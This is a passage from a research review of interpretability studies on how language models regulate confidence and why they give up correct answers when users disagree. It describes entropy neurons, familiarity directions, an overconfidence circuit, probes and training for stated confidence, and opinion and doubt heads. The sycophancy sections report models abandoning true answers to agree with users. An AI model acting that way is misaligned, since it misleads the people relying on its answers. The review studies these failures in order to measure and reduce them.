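The penalty might also make the model examine its answer more carefully, which would change the evaluation itself. The researcher could detect this by measuring sensitivity, meaning how well the model separates correct answers from wrong ones. Closer examination should improve sensitivity, whereas a higher threshold should make the model withhold more correct and wrong answers alike. If the patched state changed the decision but not the rating, the position would probably carry the evaluation and the readiness to commit as separate signals.

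## Model components that raise or lower confidence

The post-answer experiments locate a confidence signal at the line break after the answer, but they do not identify which parts of the network write or read it. Each transformer layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which then transforms the vector at each position separately. The units inside an MLP are called neurons. Several groups have found neurons, heads and whole MLPs that change a model's confidence, though not always the same kind of confidence.

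### Neurons that flatten the output distribution

Some neurons in the last layer change how confident a model is in its next token but have little effect on which token it ranks highest. They are called entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output distribution, which measures how widely probability is spread over the vocabulary. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these neurons work. They had been puzzling because they have large output weights but write almost entirely in directions that the final matrix ignores when it converts the residual stream into logits.

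Entropy neurons act through normalisation. Just before the final matrix, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. A large vector in a direction with little or no direct effect on the logits makes the whole stream longer, so the part that determines the logits ends up smaller after rescaling. For example, if that part has length 3 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, the total length rises from 3 to 5, and every logit after rescaling is three fifths of what it would have been. If the leading token was 3 logits ahead of a single rival, its lead falls to 1.8 and its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.86. This is equivalent to a temperature of 1.67, but the neuron can apply a different temperature at every token.

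To test the explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalisation scale change and once holding it fixed. Fixing the scale removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The researchers found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

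The researchers also gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens twice in a row. On the second pass, the model could predict each token by copying, and its confidence rose sharply. One entropy neuron also became more active. When the researchers held it at its earlier level, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence. This slightly increases the loss when a prediction is right, but prevents a large loss when the model is confidently wrong.

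These experiments measured next-token probabilities, so they concern log-probability confidence. When a model writes a confidence rating, an entropy neuron could make the rating more or less predictable but would hardly change which rating is most likely.

In a 2025 study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's researchers described features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that may be related to these neurons. Features are patterns of activation that respond to a particular concept or situation. Some late-layer features became active just before a certain token and lowered that token's logit. The researchers suspected that these features regulate confidence, but were unsure of their exact role.

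### Familiar names and the default refusal

A model can also adjust its behaviour before it has an answer, depending on whether it recognises the subject of the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to look for this recognition in Google's Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

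One direction responded to known entities of all four types and another to unknown ones. The first was active on the film title "12 Angry Men" and the second on "20 Angry Men". The directions that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers.

Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question in the test. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it led the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist. The added vectors were about twice the size of the residual stream, far beyond the 6% used in the abstention study, so their effects alone would be weak evidence of how the model normally works. But Ferrando and colleagues also used random directions of the same strength as a control, and refusals dropped sharply when they altered the model's weights so that no component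 could write in the unknown-entity direction.

The directions work at least partly through attention. Adding the unknown-entity direction made certain heads, which normally fetch facts from the position of the entity's name, attend less to that position. Steering had a smaller effect on what the model said about its own knowledge. Gemma leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, even an unknown one, and steering shifted this only somewhat.

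Anthropic's researchers found a related arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for the assistant's role directly activate features for being unable to answer, so the model refuses by default. Features for familiar entities, such as Michael Jordan, suppress this default. This can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name and credited the researcher with a paper they had not written, apparently because the familiar name had suppressed the refusal. The researchers leave open whether the arrangement reflects knowledge of what the model knows or just a plausible guess based on the name.

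The graphs of interacting features behind this account do not show how attention is computed, as a later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread explains. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-entity direction influences this computation, so the two studies complement each other more than they confirm each other.

A later forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, extended the tests beyond English. The model confidently answered "Dubai" when asked in Arabic about the Eiffel Tower, and steering still worked even though the answer was false. Familiarity therefore doesn't guarantee correctness, and a model that relies on it to decide whether to answer may be confident when its stored facts are wrong.

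Ferrando and colleagues also found a direction in the original Gemma 2B that tracks errors rather than familiarity. It predicted whether the model's answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, the same direction activates on statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation.

### A circuit that raises stated confidence

These studies concern token probabilities and refusals. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (April 2026), Tianyi Zhao and colleagues at the University of Virginia instead examined stated confidence, tracing the components that raise it in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

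Each model answers a factual question and then rates its answer from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, the researchers built a second prompt that replaces it with the correct answer and changes nothing else. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, a model replied "architect", so the second prompt has "politician" instead.

To compare the two runs, they needed a quantity that changes smoothly with the internal activations, which a written number does not. They used the target-set logit difference, or TSLD, read at the position that produces the rating:

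$$\text{TSLD} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{H}} \ell_c \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{L}} \ell_c$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of high ratings (70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99), $\mathcal{L}$ is a set of low ratings (0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30), and $\ell_c$ is the logit of the first token of rating $c$. A positive value means that the model favours high ratings. Changes in TSLD between the two runs correlated with changes in the written number at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

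The researchers then selected the cases in which the true answer sharply lowered TSLD. They excluded the cases in which it raised confidence because opposite effects would cancel out in an average. They were therefore looking for the circuit that makes a model more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one.

Patching every connection between components separately would take far too long, since there are 527,743 of them in Qwen and 693,267 in Llama. Zhao and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive TSLD is to a small change at each point in the network. The score for a connection from component $a$ to component $b$ is:

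$$\text{score}(a \to b) = \left(\text{out}_a^{\text{wrong}} - \text{out}_a^{\text{true}}\right) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \left.\frac{\partial\, \text{TSLD}}{\partial\, \text{input}_b}\right|_{x_k}$$

The first factor is the difference in $a$'s output between the two runs. The second is the sensitivity of TSLD to $b$'s input, averaged over $m = 5$ points $x_k$ between the two runs. The average matters because a saturated component can have a gradient near zero even when it is important.

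In Qwen, which has 36 layers, almost all the highest-scoring components were MLPs from layer 24 upwards. In Llama, which has 28 layers, they included two attention heads in layers 13 and 14, MLPs in the later layers, and several MLPs near the input. Most of the highest-scoring components were the same on all three question sets (the open trivia collections PopQA and NQOpen, and the multiple-choice test MMLU).

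Keeping only the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reproduced roughly 70% or more of the TSLD difference between the runs. Keeping more connections raised this share until it levelled off above 85%. Removing only the top 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of TSLD on the trivia questions. On PopQA, for example, Qwen's TSLD fell from 10.05 to 2.13.

The researchers also replaced individual components' outputs at the rating position with those from the true-answer run. In Llama, the head in layer 14 had the largest effect, while several of the high-scoring early MLPs had no effect and probably only pass information on. Replacing the top ten components together lowered Qwen's TSLD on PopQA by about 8.5. Their separate effects add up to about 20.3, so they overlap heavily.

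This is good evidence that the components transmit the difference, but weaker evidence that they create it, because late MLPs at the rating position sit just before the output, and almost anything that affects the rating has to pass through that point.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to the answer the model has committed to, whether or not it is true. Their main evidence is a test on Qwen that replaced the wrong answer with something other than the truth. A plausible but wrong occupation, "priest" in the Feilden example, lowered TSLD by 7.71, nearly as much as the truth did (8.50). An unrelated phrase, "board game", lowered it by 8.68.

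This conclusion is limited because the selected cases included only questions where the truth had already failed to raise confidence. In the excluded cases, where the truth did raise it, the same method found ten entirely different top components, so other parts of Qwen may respond to the truth. The replacement test is also equally consistent with the circuit registering how strongly the model itself favours an answer, because all of the replacements are answers that the model did not choose.

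### Whether the repair restores information

After finding the circuit, Zhao and colleagues used it to correct the ratings of all answers, right and wrong. In mean ablation, they replaced the outputs of the top ten components at the rating position with averages from the true-answer runs. In steering, they subtracted a multiple of the average difference between wrong-answer and true-answer runs. Neither method changed the answers.

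The study's main result is for Llama on PopQA, where mean ablation cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.570 to 0.018. However, a model can get a low ECE by giving every answer the same confidence, if that confidence matches its overall accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether the corrected ratings still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The study doesn't report AUROC, which measures this, but its Brier scores allow a good estimate.

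| PopQA ratings | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, unchanged | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama, mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Llama, steering at 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama, steering at 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |
| Qwen, unchanged | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen, steering at 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen, steering at 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

If a model gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy $a$, its Brier score is $a(1-a)$. Llama's score of 0.161 after ablation matches this formula at an accuracy of about 20%, which is likely for Llama on PopQA, given that Qwen got 17.0% right. The steering results also fit a constant confidence. Stronger steering should eventually remove all useful variation from the ratings, and Llama's Brier score stayed between 0.161 and 0.163 at strengths of 0.6 and above.

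Steering at 0.5 left Llama less well calibrated than ablation did but gave it a better Brier score. The answers were identical in both cases, so whatever their accuracy, the steered ratings must have separated right answers from wrong ones better. Ablation must therefore have removed information that was still available under moderate steering.

Most of the improvement requires no access to the network. If Llama's unchanged ratings were 57 points too high on average, as the ECE suggests, subtracting 57 points from every rating would cut the Brier score from 0.495 to about 0.170. Zhao and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the ratings of answers whose correctness is known. It reduced Llama's ECE to 0.008 without changing the order of the ratings.

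Ablation seems to make Llama report about 20% for nearly every answer. Strong steering had a similar effect on Qwen, whose ECE and Brier score both equalled its accuracy, as they would if it had rated every answer 0. Moderate steering is more useful. It gave Qwen a Brier score of 0.130, better than the 0.141 of a constant forecast, so the ratings kept some information. On MMLU, however, the best steered ratings scored 0.263, worse than the 0.234 a constant forecast would score at Qwen's accuracy of 62.5%.

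Even the good result does not show that steering restored information to the ratings. The original ratings may have contained the same information but been too high overall, which would worsen their Brier score. Computing AUROC before and after steering on the same answers would settle this. For now, the circuit seems more to control the general level of stated confidence than to keep the model's knowledge of its errors out of its ratings. If it were blocking that knowledge, removing it should make the ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

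### Setting the rating from a probe

Miao and Ungar argue that a model's stated confidence fails to use information the model contains about its accuracy, and they supply that information from outside. Their evidence comes from a probe trained to predict the share of correct answers when a model answers the same question 50 times. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with that share, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence.

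They also checked whether the probes for accuracy and stated confidence looked unrelated only because each used a single direction. They found ten directions for each quantity and removed the ten for accuracy from the activations. The remaining activations still predicted stated confidence, retaining 96% to 99% of the explained variance. This is more convincing than the near-zero cosine similarity, but it is also limited because the two quantities came from different prompts.

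Their repair has two stages. The probe first estimates from the question how likely the model is to answer correctly. The researchers then steer the model by whatever amount should make it state that number. On maths problems, this cut the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. (Their Brier scores compare average confidence with the success rate over 50 attempts, not with single answers, so they are much lower than those in the table above.)

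Unlike mean ablation, this method sets targets that vary by question, so the ratings can carry information about accuracy, but that information comes from the probe. The steering direction comes from prompts that tell the model how confident to sound, for instance by telling it to assume it is likely wrong. The model then writes the number the researchers have chosen, which a developer could read directly from the probe. The experiment shows that activations contain a usable estimate of accuracy and that ratings are easy to move. It does not establish that the model has its own way of turning that estimate into a rating, or repair one if it exists.

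Miao and Ungar also propose that solving a problem disrupts confidence. Their evidence is that the directions for confidence and accuracy pointed opposite ways when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in one response. The printed prompt makes this explanation doubtful, because it puts the confidence rating before the solution. The activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so under the causal mask later reasoning cannot have affected them. The instruction to solve the problem might have affected them, perhaps because the model prepares for a different task.

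### Training a model to state better confidence

If a model has the information but does not report it, training might teach it to. Jon-Paul Cacioli tested this on Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, fixing the protocol and stopping rule in advance. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.554. A probe in the middle layers at the answer's last token reached 0.837 on the same task.

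Cacioli had a model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and set a confidence target for each question based on how many answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most frequent answers paired with these targets. According to the protocol, the training set included only questions whose most frequent answer was correct, so that the model would not learn false answers.

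AUROC fell to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the stopping rule ended the planned study. The method failed because the filter had removed almost every example of low confidence, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli kept all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774 on new questions. A copy trained on the same answers with shuffled targets reached only 0.501, so practice with the format was not enough to produce the gain. The model trained on unshuffled targets stated either 5% or 95% in nearly every case. It was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. By contrast, Llama's ratings after ablation were well calibrated but nearly uninformative.

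The targets depend on an answer key, which is needed to count the correct samples, although Cacioli describes the targets as coming from the model's own sampling and not from an outside judge of correctness. The key is also why the ten samples predicted correctness almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Agreement among the samples alone could not have done this, because a model can repeat the same mistake ten times.

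The follow-up suggests that training can reduce the gap between internal and stated confidence, since the new ratings came close to what a probe could read from the original model. But the model may have learned a new classifier for questions of this kind rather than learning to report an existing signal, and AUROC reached only 0.616 on MMLU, which was not part of the training. Accuracy on the trivia questions also fell by 7.5 percentage points, so training changed the answers as well as the ratings.

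Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that distillation changed models' internal confidence but not necessarily how decisively they wrote.

### Whether the components form one pathway

The familiarity features, the post-answer state and the overconfidence circuit could be successive stages of one process. Familiarity features respond to names in the question, and the post-answer state forms once the answer is complete. Attention heads might then carry that state to the rating position, where late MLPs convert it into higher probabilities for high or low numbers. Entropy neurons would play a minor part at most, because they adjust the spread of probabilities after the model has selected a number.

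The components' depths are compatible with this account. MLPs cannot read information from other positions, so other components must move it to them. Llama's two heads, which sit about halfway up the network, are candidates. In Gemma 3 27B, information moved from the line break to the rating position at a similar relative depth, in layers 30 to 36 of 62. Both lines of work also found mechanisms that track the model's commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

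All of this evidence is circumstantial. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues would give the same results if the heads read the answer tokens directly. Zhao and colleagues cite the work on the post-answer state but did not test whether it connects to their circuit. Their prompts also differ in form, because the model's answer ends a chat turn and a new user message follows, so the position that stores an evaluation may not be a line break. A rating also does not always need a post-answer state, since the models that Miao and Ungar steered had not answered.

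Both groups have worked with Qwen 2.5 7B, where a direct test would be fairly simple. Its ten highest-scoring components on PopQA are nine MLPs in layers 18 to 27 and one attention head in layer 20. The experimenter would run a prompt with the model's wrong answer, patch in the post-answer vector from the run with the true answer, and record the ten components' outputs. If the components belong to the same pathway, their outputs should move towards their values in the true-answer run, and the rating should fall. The experimenter would then repeat the patch while holding the ten components at their original values. If the rating still fell by the same amount, the patch would be affecting it by another route.

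## What happens inside a model when it gives way to disagreement

Some researchers have looked inside models that give up a correct answer when a user disagrees, a situation that the studies of confidence components did not include. Such a model might lose the correct answer internally, or keep it but output the user's answer instead. Its threshold for switching might also fall, so that weaker opposition changes its answer.

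### How a stated opinion displaces the answer

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models of similar size on MMLU questions, with or without a line such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's answer was always wrong. When the prompt included this opinion, the models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average.

A logit lens analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, showed when a user's opinion takes effect. The logit lens converts the residual stream after each layer into logits, which show the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Without an opinion in the prompt, the model began to prefer the correct answer around layers 16 to 19. With an opinion, that preference never became strong, and the model began to favor the user's answer at about layer 19.

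Logit lens results suggest that the model never settles on the correct answer before agreeing with the user, although the word "overridden" implies that it does. A patching test doesn't settle which account is right. Wang and colleagues copied the vector at layer 32 from the run without a user opinion into the run with one, and agreement with the user fell by 36%. But layer 32 is Llama's last, so the patch mostly transfers a finished answer and would work whatever the earlier layers had done.

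Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found an earlier step in the same Llama model. They used MMLU science questions that Llama answered correctly alone but got wrong after a user endorsed a wrong option. They patched the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, from the run without an opinion into the run with one, and measured how far this restored the correct answer:

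$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the user's answer. If the correct answer led by 4 without the opinion and trailed by 2 with it, a patch that restored a lead of 1 would score 0.5.

To separate the effect of the opinion from the ordinary process of picking an answer, the researchers ran a control that left out the opinion and swapped the letters of two options, for example moving the correct answer from D to B. Patching this run had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17, where the model picks its answer. In the run with an opinion, patching began to help at about layer 12. Information about the opinion therefore reaches the last position several layers before an answer does.

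Chen and colleagues then patched attention heads one at a time. Some heads before layer 17, which they call opinion heads, mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. From layer 17 on, largely the same heads mattered with or without an opinion. These retrieval heads carried the correct answer when there was no opinion and the user's answer when there was one.

The test used only questions on which Llama followed the user, so the starting rate was 100%. Restoring four opinion heads to their outputs from the run without an opinion cut that rate to 13.5%. Removing a single opinion head raised accuracy by up to 44% when the user stated an opinion and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 6%. Events occurred in the same order in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, but involved more heads.

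An opinion head seems to carry a pointer to the user's preferred option rather than the answer itself. Moving a retrieval head's output into an unrelated trivia question made the wrong answer from the original question much more likely. Moving an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect. Opinion heads also mattered when the user described the answer without using any of its words, and when the user proposed another answer after the model had replied. In each case, eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as in the original test.

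This account identifies the components, the information they carry and how much of the behaviour depends on them. The patching shows that yielding depends on these heads, but not that their outputs alone would make a model yield. Testing that would require the reverse patch, which copies the heads' outputs from a run with an opinion in the prompt into a run of the same question without one.

### Whether the correct answer survives

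When researchers remove an opinion head, Llama often answers correctly again, so the information it needs must still be available elsewhere in the network. The order of the prompt helps explain this. In at least one version of the experiment, the opinion comes after the question and the options, so the causal mask prevents it from changing what the model computed at those earlier positions.

Llama therefore retains the correct answer, but it does not first select it and then suppress it. At the last position, the logit lens shows no layer at which the correct answer is clearly ahead, so a developer could not recover it just by reading the model's choice from a middle layer.

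A test outside the conversation also suggests that models still know the correct answer after giving way. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes two models that gave way to users who held false assumptions. When asked in a fresh prompt to choose between the false assumption and its correction, the models chose the correction more than 95% of the time, even for conversations in which they had given way immediately. This rules out ignorance as the cause, but it does not show that the knowledge was active during the conversation.

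In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattery. They found a separate direction for each in several models, and could strengthen or weaken one behaviour without affecting the others. A model probably could not distinguish the two kinds of agreement without some internal information about whether the user was right. However, a direction that separates them might partly represent whether the user's claim is true, rather than two ways of agreeing.

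### Doubt without an alternative

In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the user objected without naming another answer, saying only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama gave up 38.6% of its correct answers, Mistral 10.7% and Gemma 0.8%.

In Llama, this kind of doubt involved mostly different heads. Only four of the ten strongest were also among the strongest for a stated opinion, and the heads' effects in the two settings correlated at 0.27. Several of the heads specific to doubt carried the correct answer after the user objected, and restoring their earlier outputs helped the model return to it. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the original answer, which allows another to replace it.

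The patching supports this reading, but the two runs differ in more than the objection. The earlier outputs come from a prompt that ends before the model's first answer, while the second run includes that answer. A head that carries the correct answer in the second run may therefore be copying it from the model's own reply. A control with a neutral second message, such as a request to repeat the answer, would show which changes come from the objection.

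Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of doubt in two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Probes on Gemma's residual stream distinguished yielding from standing firm with 99.6% accuracy. That figure may be less impressive than it looks, because the example dialogues include the model's second reply, so a probe could succeed by detecting an apology the model had already written.

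Although the probes were accurate, steering the residual stream or the MLPs along their directions worked poorly. Steering a small set of middle-layer attention heads worked better, lowering the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama, but only from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma. The influential heads attended more to the user's expression of doubt than other heads did. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) treats this evidence as non-causal because steering had limited success, but that criticism fits the Gemma result better than the Llama result.

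*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* shows that a probe can appear to detect capitulation but fail on new questions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction appeared to separate yielding from standing firm with an AUROC of 0.81, but the best result on questions not used to find it was 0.582. In Llama-3.2-1B, the AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.548, no better than with shuffled labels. The same procedure perfectly detected whether the prompt contained pushback, so the method was sound. These models are smaller than the ones Genadi and colleagues used, and other methods might find a signal that a single direction cannot capture.

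### Components shared with useful changes of mind

A model should change its answer when it receives a good correction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested whether giving way to users depends on the same parts of the network as these useful changes.

In behavioural tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 also missed many chances to correct its mistakes.

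The researchers ran the internal test on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They collected 512 examples in which each model had yielded to a user's unsupported assertion or doubt. For every weight $w$, they calculated $-w\,\partial \ell / \partial w$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the yielding answer. This score estimates how much less likely that answer would become if the weight were zero. They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, out of the billions in each model.

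Llama now yielded to users on 37.5% of test questions, down from 57.4%, and Qwen on 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location made almost no difference. The models' general abilities and their ability to learn new labels from examples in the prompt stayed close to their original levels.

The pruning also made the models less responsive to reliable sources, although the examples used to choose the weights included no such sources. The table shows how far each claim moved the model's log-odds in the direction the claim supported.

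| Claim | Llama, before / after pruning | Reduction | Qwen, before / after pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 / 3.63 | 35% | 16.37 / 9.42 | 42% |
| User doubts a correct answer | 3.33 / 2.97 | 11% | 14.05 / 8.53 | 39% |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 / 3.88 | 40% | 24.97 / 15.91 | 36% |
| Reliable source corrects a wrong answer | 6.14 / 2.86 | 53% | 24.86 / 18.72 | 25% |

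The pruning is a poor treatment for sycophancy in Llama, because it weakened the effect of good corrections more than that of users' false assertions. The result also shows that the pruned weights are not specific to users or to false claims.

The pruning barely affected Llama's response to doubt, even though half of the examples used to choose the weights contained doubt. Chen and colleagues found largely separate heads for doubt and assertion in the same model, so two quite different methods gave similar results. In Qwen, pruning reduced the responses to doubt and assertion about equally, so the separation may not hold for every model.

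Shapira and colleagues also chose weights using only claims from reliable sources. Of these weights, 38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen were also chosen for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples gave overlaps of 84.7% in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen, while a selection based on factual recall gave about 1%. Sycophancy and the response to reliable sources therefore share some weights, but far from all. The study does not establish what the shared weights compute. Since Chen and colleagues used the same version of Llama, researchers could check whether these weights belong to the opinion heads.

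### Whether the threshold changes

When a model picks the option with the highest logit, subtracting a fixed amount from the logit of its earlier answer makes it switch on weaker evidence, without changing how it assesses that evidence. The attention heads that respond to doubt could have this effect if they suppress the earlier answer regardless of how good it is.

In the pruning study, before any pruning, a user's doubt lowered the log-odds of correct answers more than those of wrong answers, by 3.33 versus 1.59 in Llama and 14.05 versus 11.71 in Qwen. This is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, a fixed penalty, which would lower both equally. The models were probably more confident in their correct answers and so had more confidence to lose, but a fixed penalty would not depend on initial confidence.

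When Genadi and colleagues steered Llama 3.2, its accuracy after the challenge rose from 37.2% to 49.3%. Their figures imply that the share of questions on which it kept a correct answer rose from about 25% to 38%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong one stayed at 11% or 12%. In Gemma, more than half of the improvement came from correcting wrong answers. A higher threshold for switching could explain Llama's result but not Gemma's, since a model that switches less readily should correct fewer mistakes.

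None of these studies measures a threshold separately from the evidence, as a signal-detection analysis would. The opinion heads can explain the effect of a stated opinion without a changed threshold, because they add support for a particular option. Whether bare doubt changes the threshold is still unknown.

### One treatment for sycophancy and stubbornness

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, tried to reduce sycophancy and stubbornness together. They asked a model each question in six ways. In the table, A is the correct answer, which the model gives without help, W is a wrong answer from the user, and X is a different answer supported by a short passage.

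| Condition | User claims | Passage supports | Answer the test requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | nothing | no passage | A |
| Correct pressure | A | no passage | A |
| Incorrect pressure | W | no passage | A |
| Consistent context | nothing | A | A |
| Conflicting context | nothing | X | X |
| Joint | W | X | X |

A response counts as sycophantic if it gives the user's wrong answer W. It counts as stubborn if it repeats A when the passage supports X.

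This stubbornness differs from choice-supportive bias because the prompt in the main test does not contain the model's earlier answer. The researchers also deliberately made the conflicting passages false, for example by replacing the correct name with another. A model counted as stubborn in this test has the facts right but has failed to follow the passage.

The method needs no training. In a separate call, the model quotes the parts of the prompt that contain user pressure or relevant information. When it then answers, the method reduces attention to the pressure and increases attention to the information. Suppose the quoted pressure receives 20% of the attention at some position. On Qwen3.5-9B, the method multiplies this by 0.3 and rescales the total to 100%, which leaves about 7%. If the quoted information then has 10%, the method raises its share to 60%.

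He and colleagues compared this with earlier methods. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B on 182 questions.

| Method | Followed the user's wrong claim | Followed the conflicting passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| Filtering the input | 9.3% | 31.3% |
| Decoding that favours context | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| Reweighting automatically chosen tokens | 30.8% | 58.2% |
| Suppressing pressure and amplifying information | 6.0% | 60.2% |

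The new method did best on both measures and did not reduce accuracy when the user or the passage was right. Its success depended on choosing the right tokens. When the researchers applied the same changes to random tokens, the gap between the two measures fell from 54.1 points to 11.8.

It reduced sycophancy much more than stubbornness. With a conflicting passage and no user claim, the model followed the passage in 62.1% of cases, up from 57.1%. In the joint condition, it followed the passage in 58.2% of cases, up from 44.0%, and the user in 5.5%, down from 22.5%. The share of remaining answers, which include every stubborn one, rose from 33.5% to 36.3%. The whole gain in following the passage in that condition therefore came from cases in which the model would otherwise have followed the user. He and colleagues also report that the models' tendency to keep their neutral answer changed much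 less than their tendency to follow the user.

In a two-turn version, the model answered before it received the claim or passage. With the method applied, the same Qwen model followed the passage over the user in 75.1% of joint cases, compared with 30.1% without treatment and 52.6% with a prompt explaining the difference between claims and evidence. The model's earlier answer was visible, but the method acted only on the user's new message. An experiment on choice-supportive bias would also have to hide the model's own answer or reduce attention to it.

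In this setting, He and colleagues retested Genadi and colleagues' head steering. Across five models, the steering changed the gap between following passages and following users by at most about 4 points, and the gap shrank in two of them.

Filtering the input made the model less responsive to both users and passages, while decoding that favours context made it more responsive to both. Together with the pruning results, these failures suggest that a model has a general responsiveness to claims in its prompt, with too much producing sycophancy and too little producing stubbornness about passages. If so, adjusting that responsiveness alone would relieve one problem but worsen the other, unless the model also learned to tell good sources from bad ones. The new method's success is not evidence that the two problems share a cause, because the method makes opposite changes to two different parts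 of the prompt.

### Assertions, arguments and advice

The two-turn experiment by Kumaran and colleagues used advice from another model with a stated accuracy. The patching studies used bare opinions and doubts, so their findings may not carry over. Opinion heads could respond to such advice, since the adviser also names an option. But a signal that only identifies an option contains no information about the adviser's reliability, so it may not explain overweighting, in which a model shifts too much for a given reliability.

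Models respond to how reliable a source is said to be. Shapira and colleagues described sources as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed the sources' false claims more often as the figure rose. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that switched mostly chose the source's answer. So some component must adjust a claim's effect according to how well supported the claim appears. The pruning experiment cannot identify this component, because 90% was the only stated accuracy among its reliable sources, and the reported results pool those sources with experts and textbooks.

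Wang and colleagues found no such adjustment for users who claimed expertise. Introducing the user as a beginner or a professor changed agreement by at most 4.4% in any of their seven models, and in Llama the internal vectors for the different levels of expertise largely overlapped. These models were older and smaller, and a user's description of themselves may influence a model less than an outside reference does. The wording of the opinion had a larger effect. On average, the models agreed 13.6% more often with opinions phrased as "I believe" than with those phrased as "they believe".

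Arguments are the least explored of these inputs. Shapira and colleagues included messages such as "The relevant principle points to {b}", with a letter in place of {b}, which refer to a reason without giving it. Llama yielded to these 89.7% of the time before pruning and 55.4% after. A real argument gives the model content to check, so it may involve other components. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, which found that persuasion redirects attention heads that retrieve an answer. That resembles the last stage of the process for stated opinions, but Sun and colleagues traced the earlier stage only to a band of layers.

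*Not One Belief* (2026) points out that most studies combine the user's disagreement with a specific alternative answer. When it separated the two in behavioural tests, challenges with no alternative made models give up correct answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones.

### What preference training contributes

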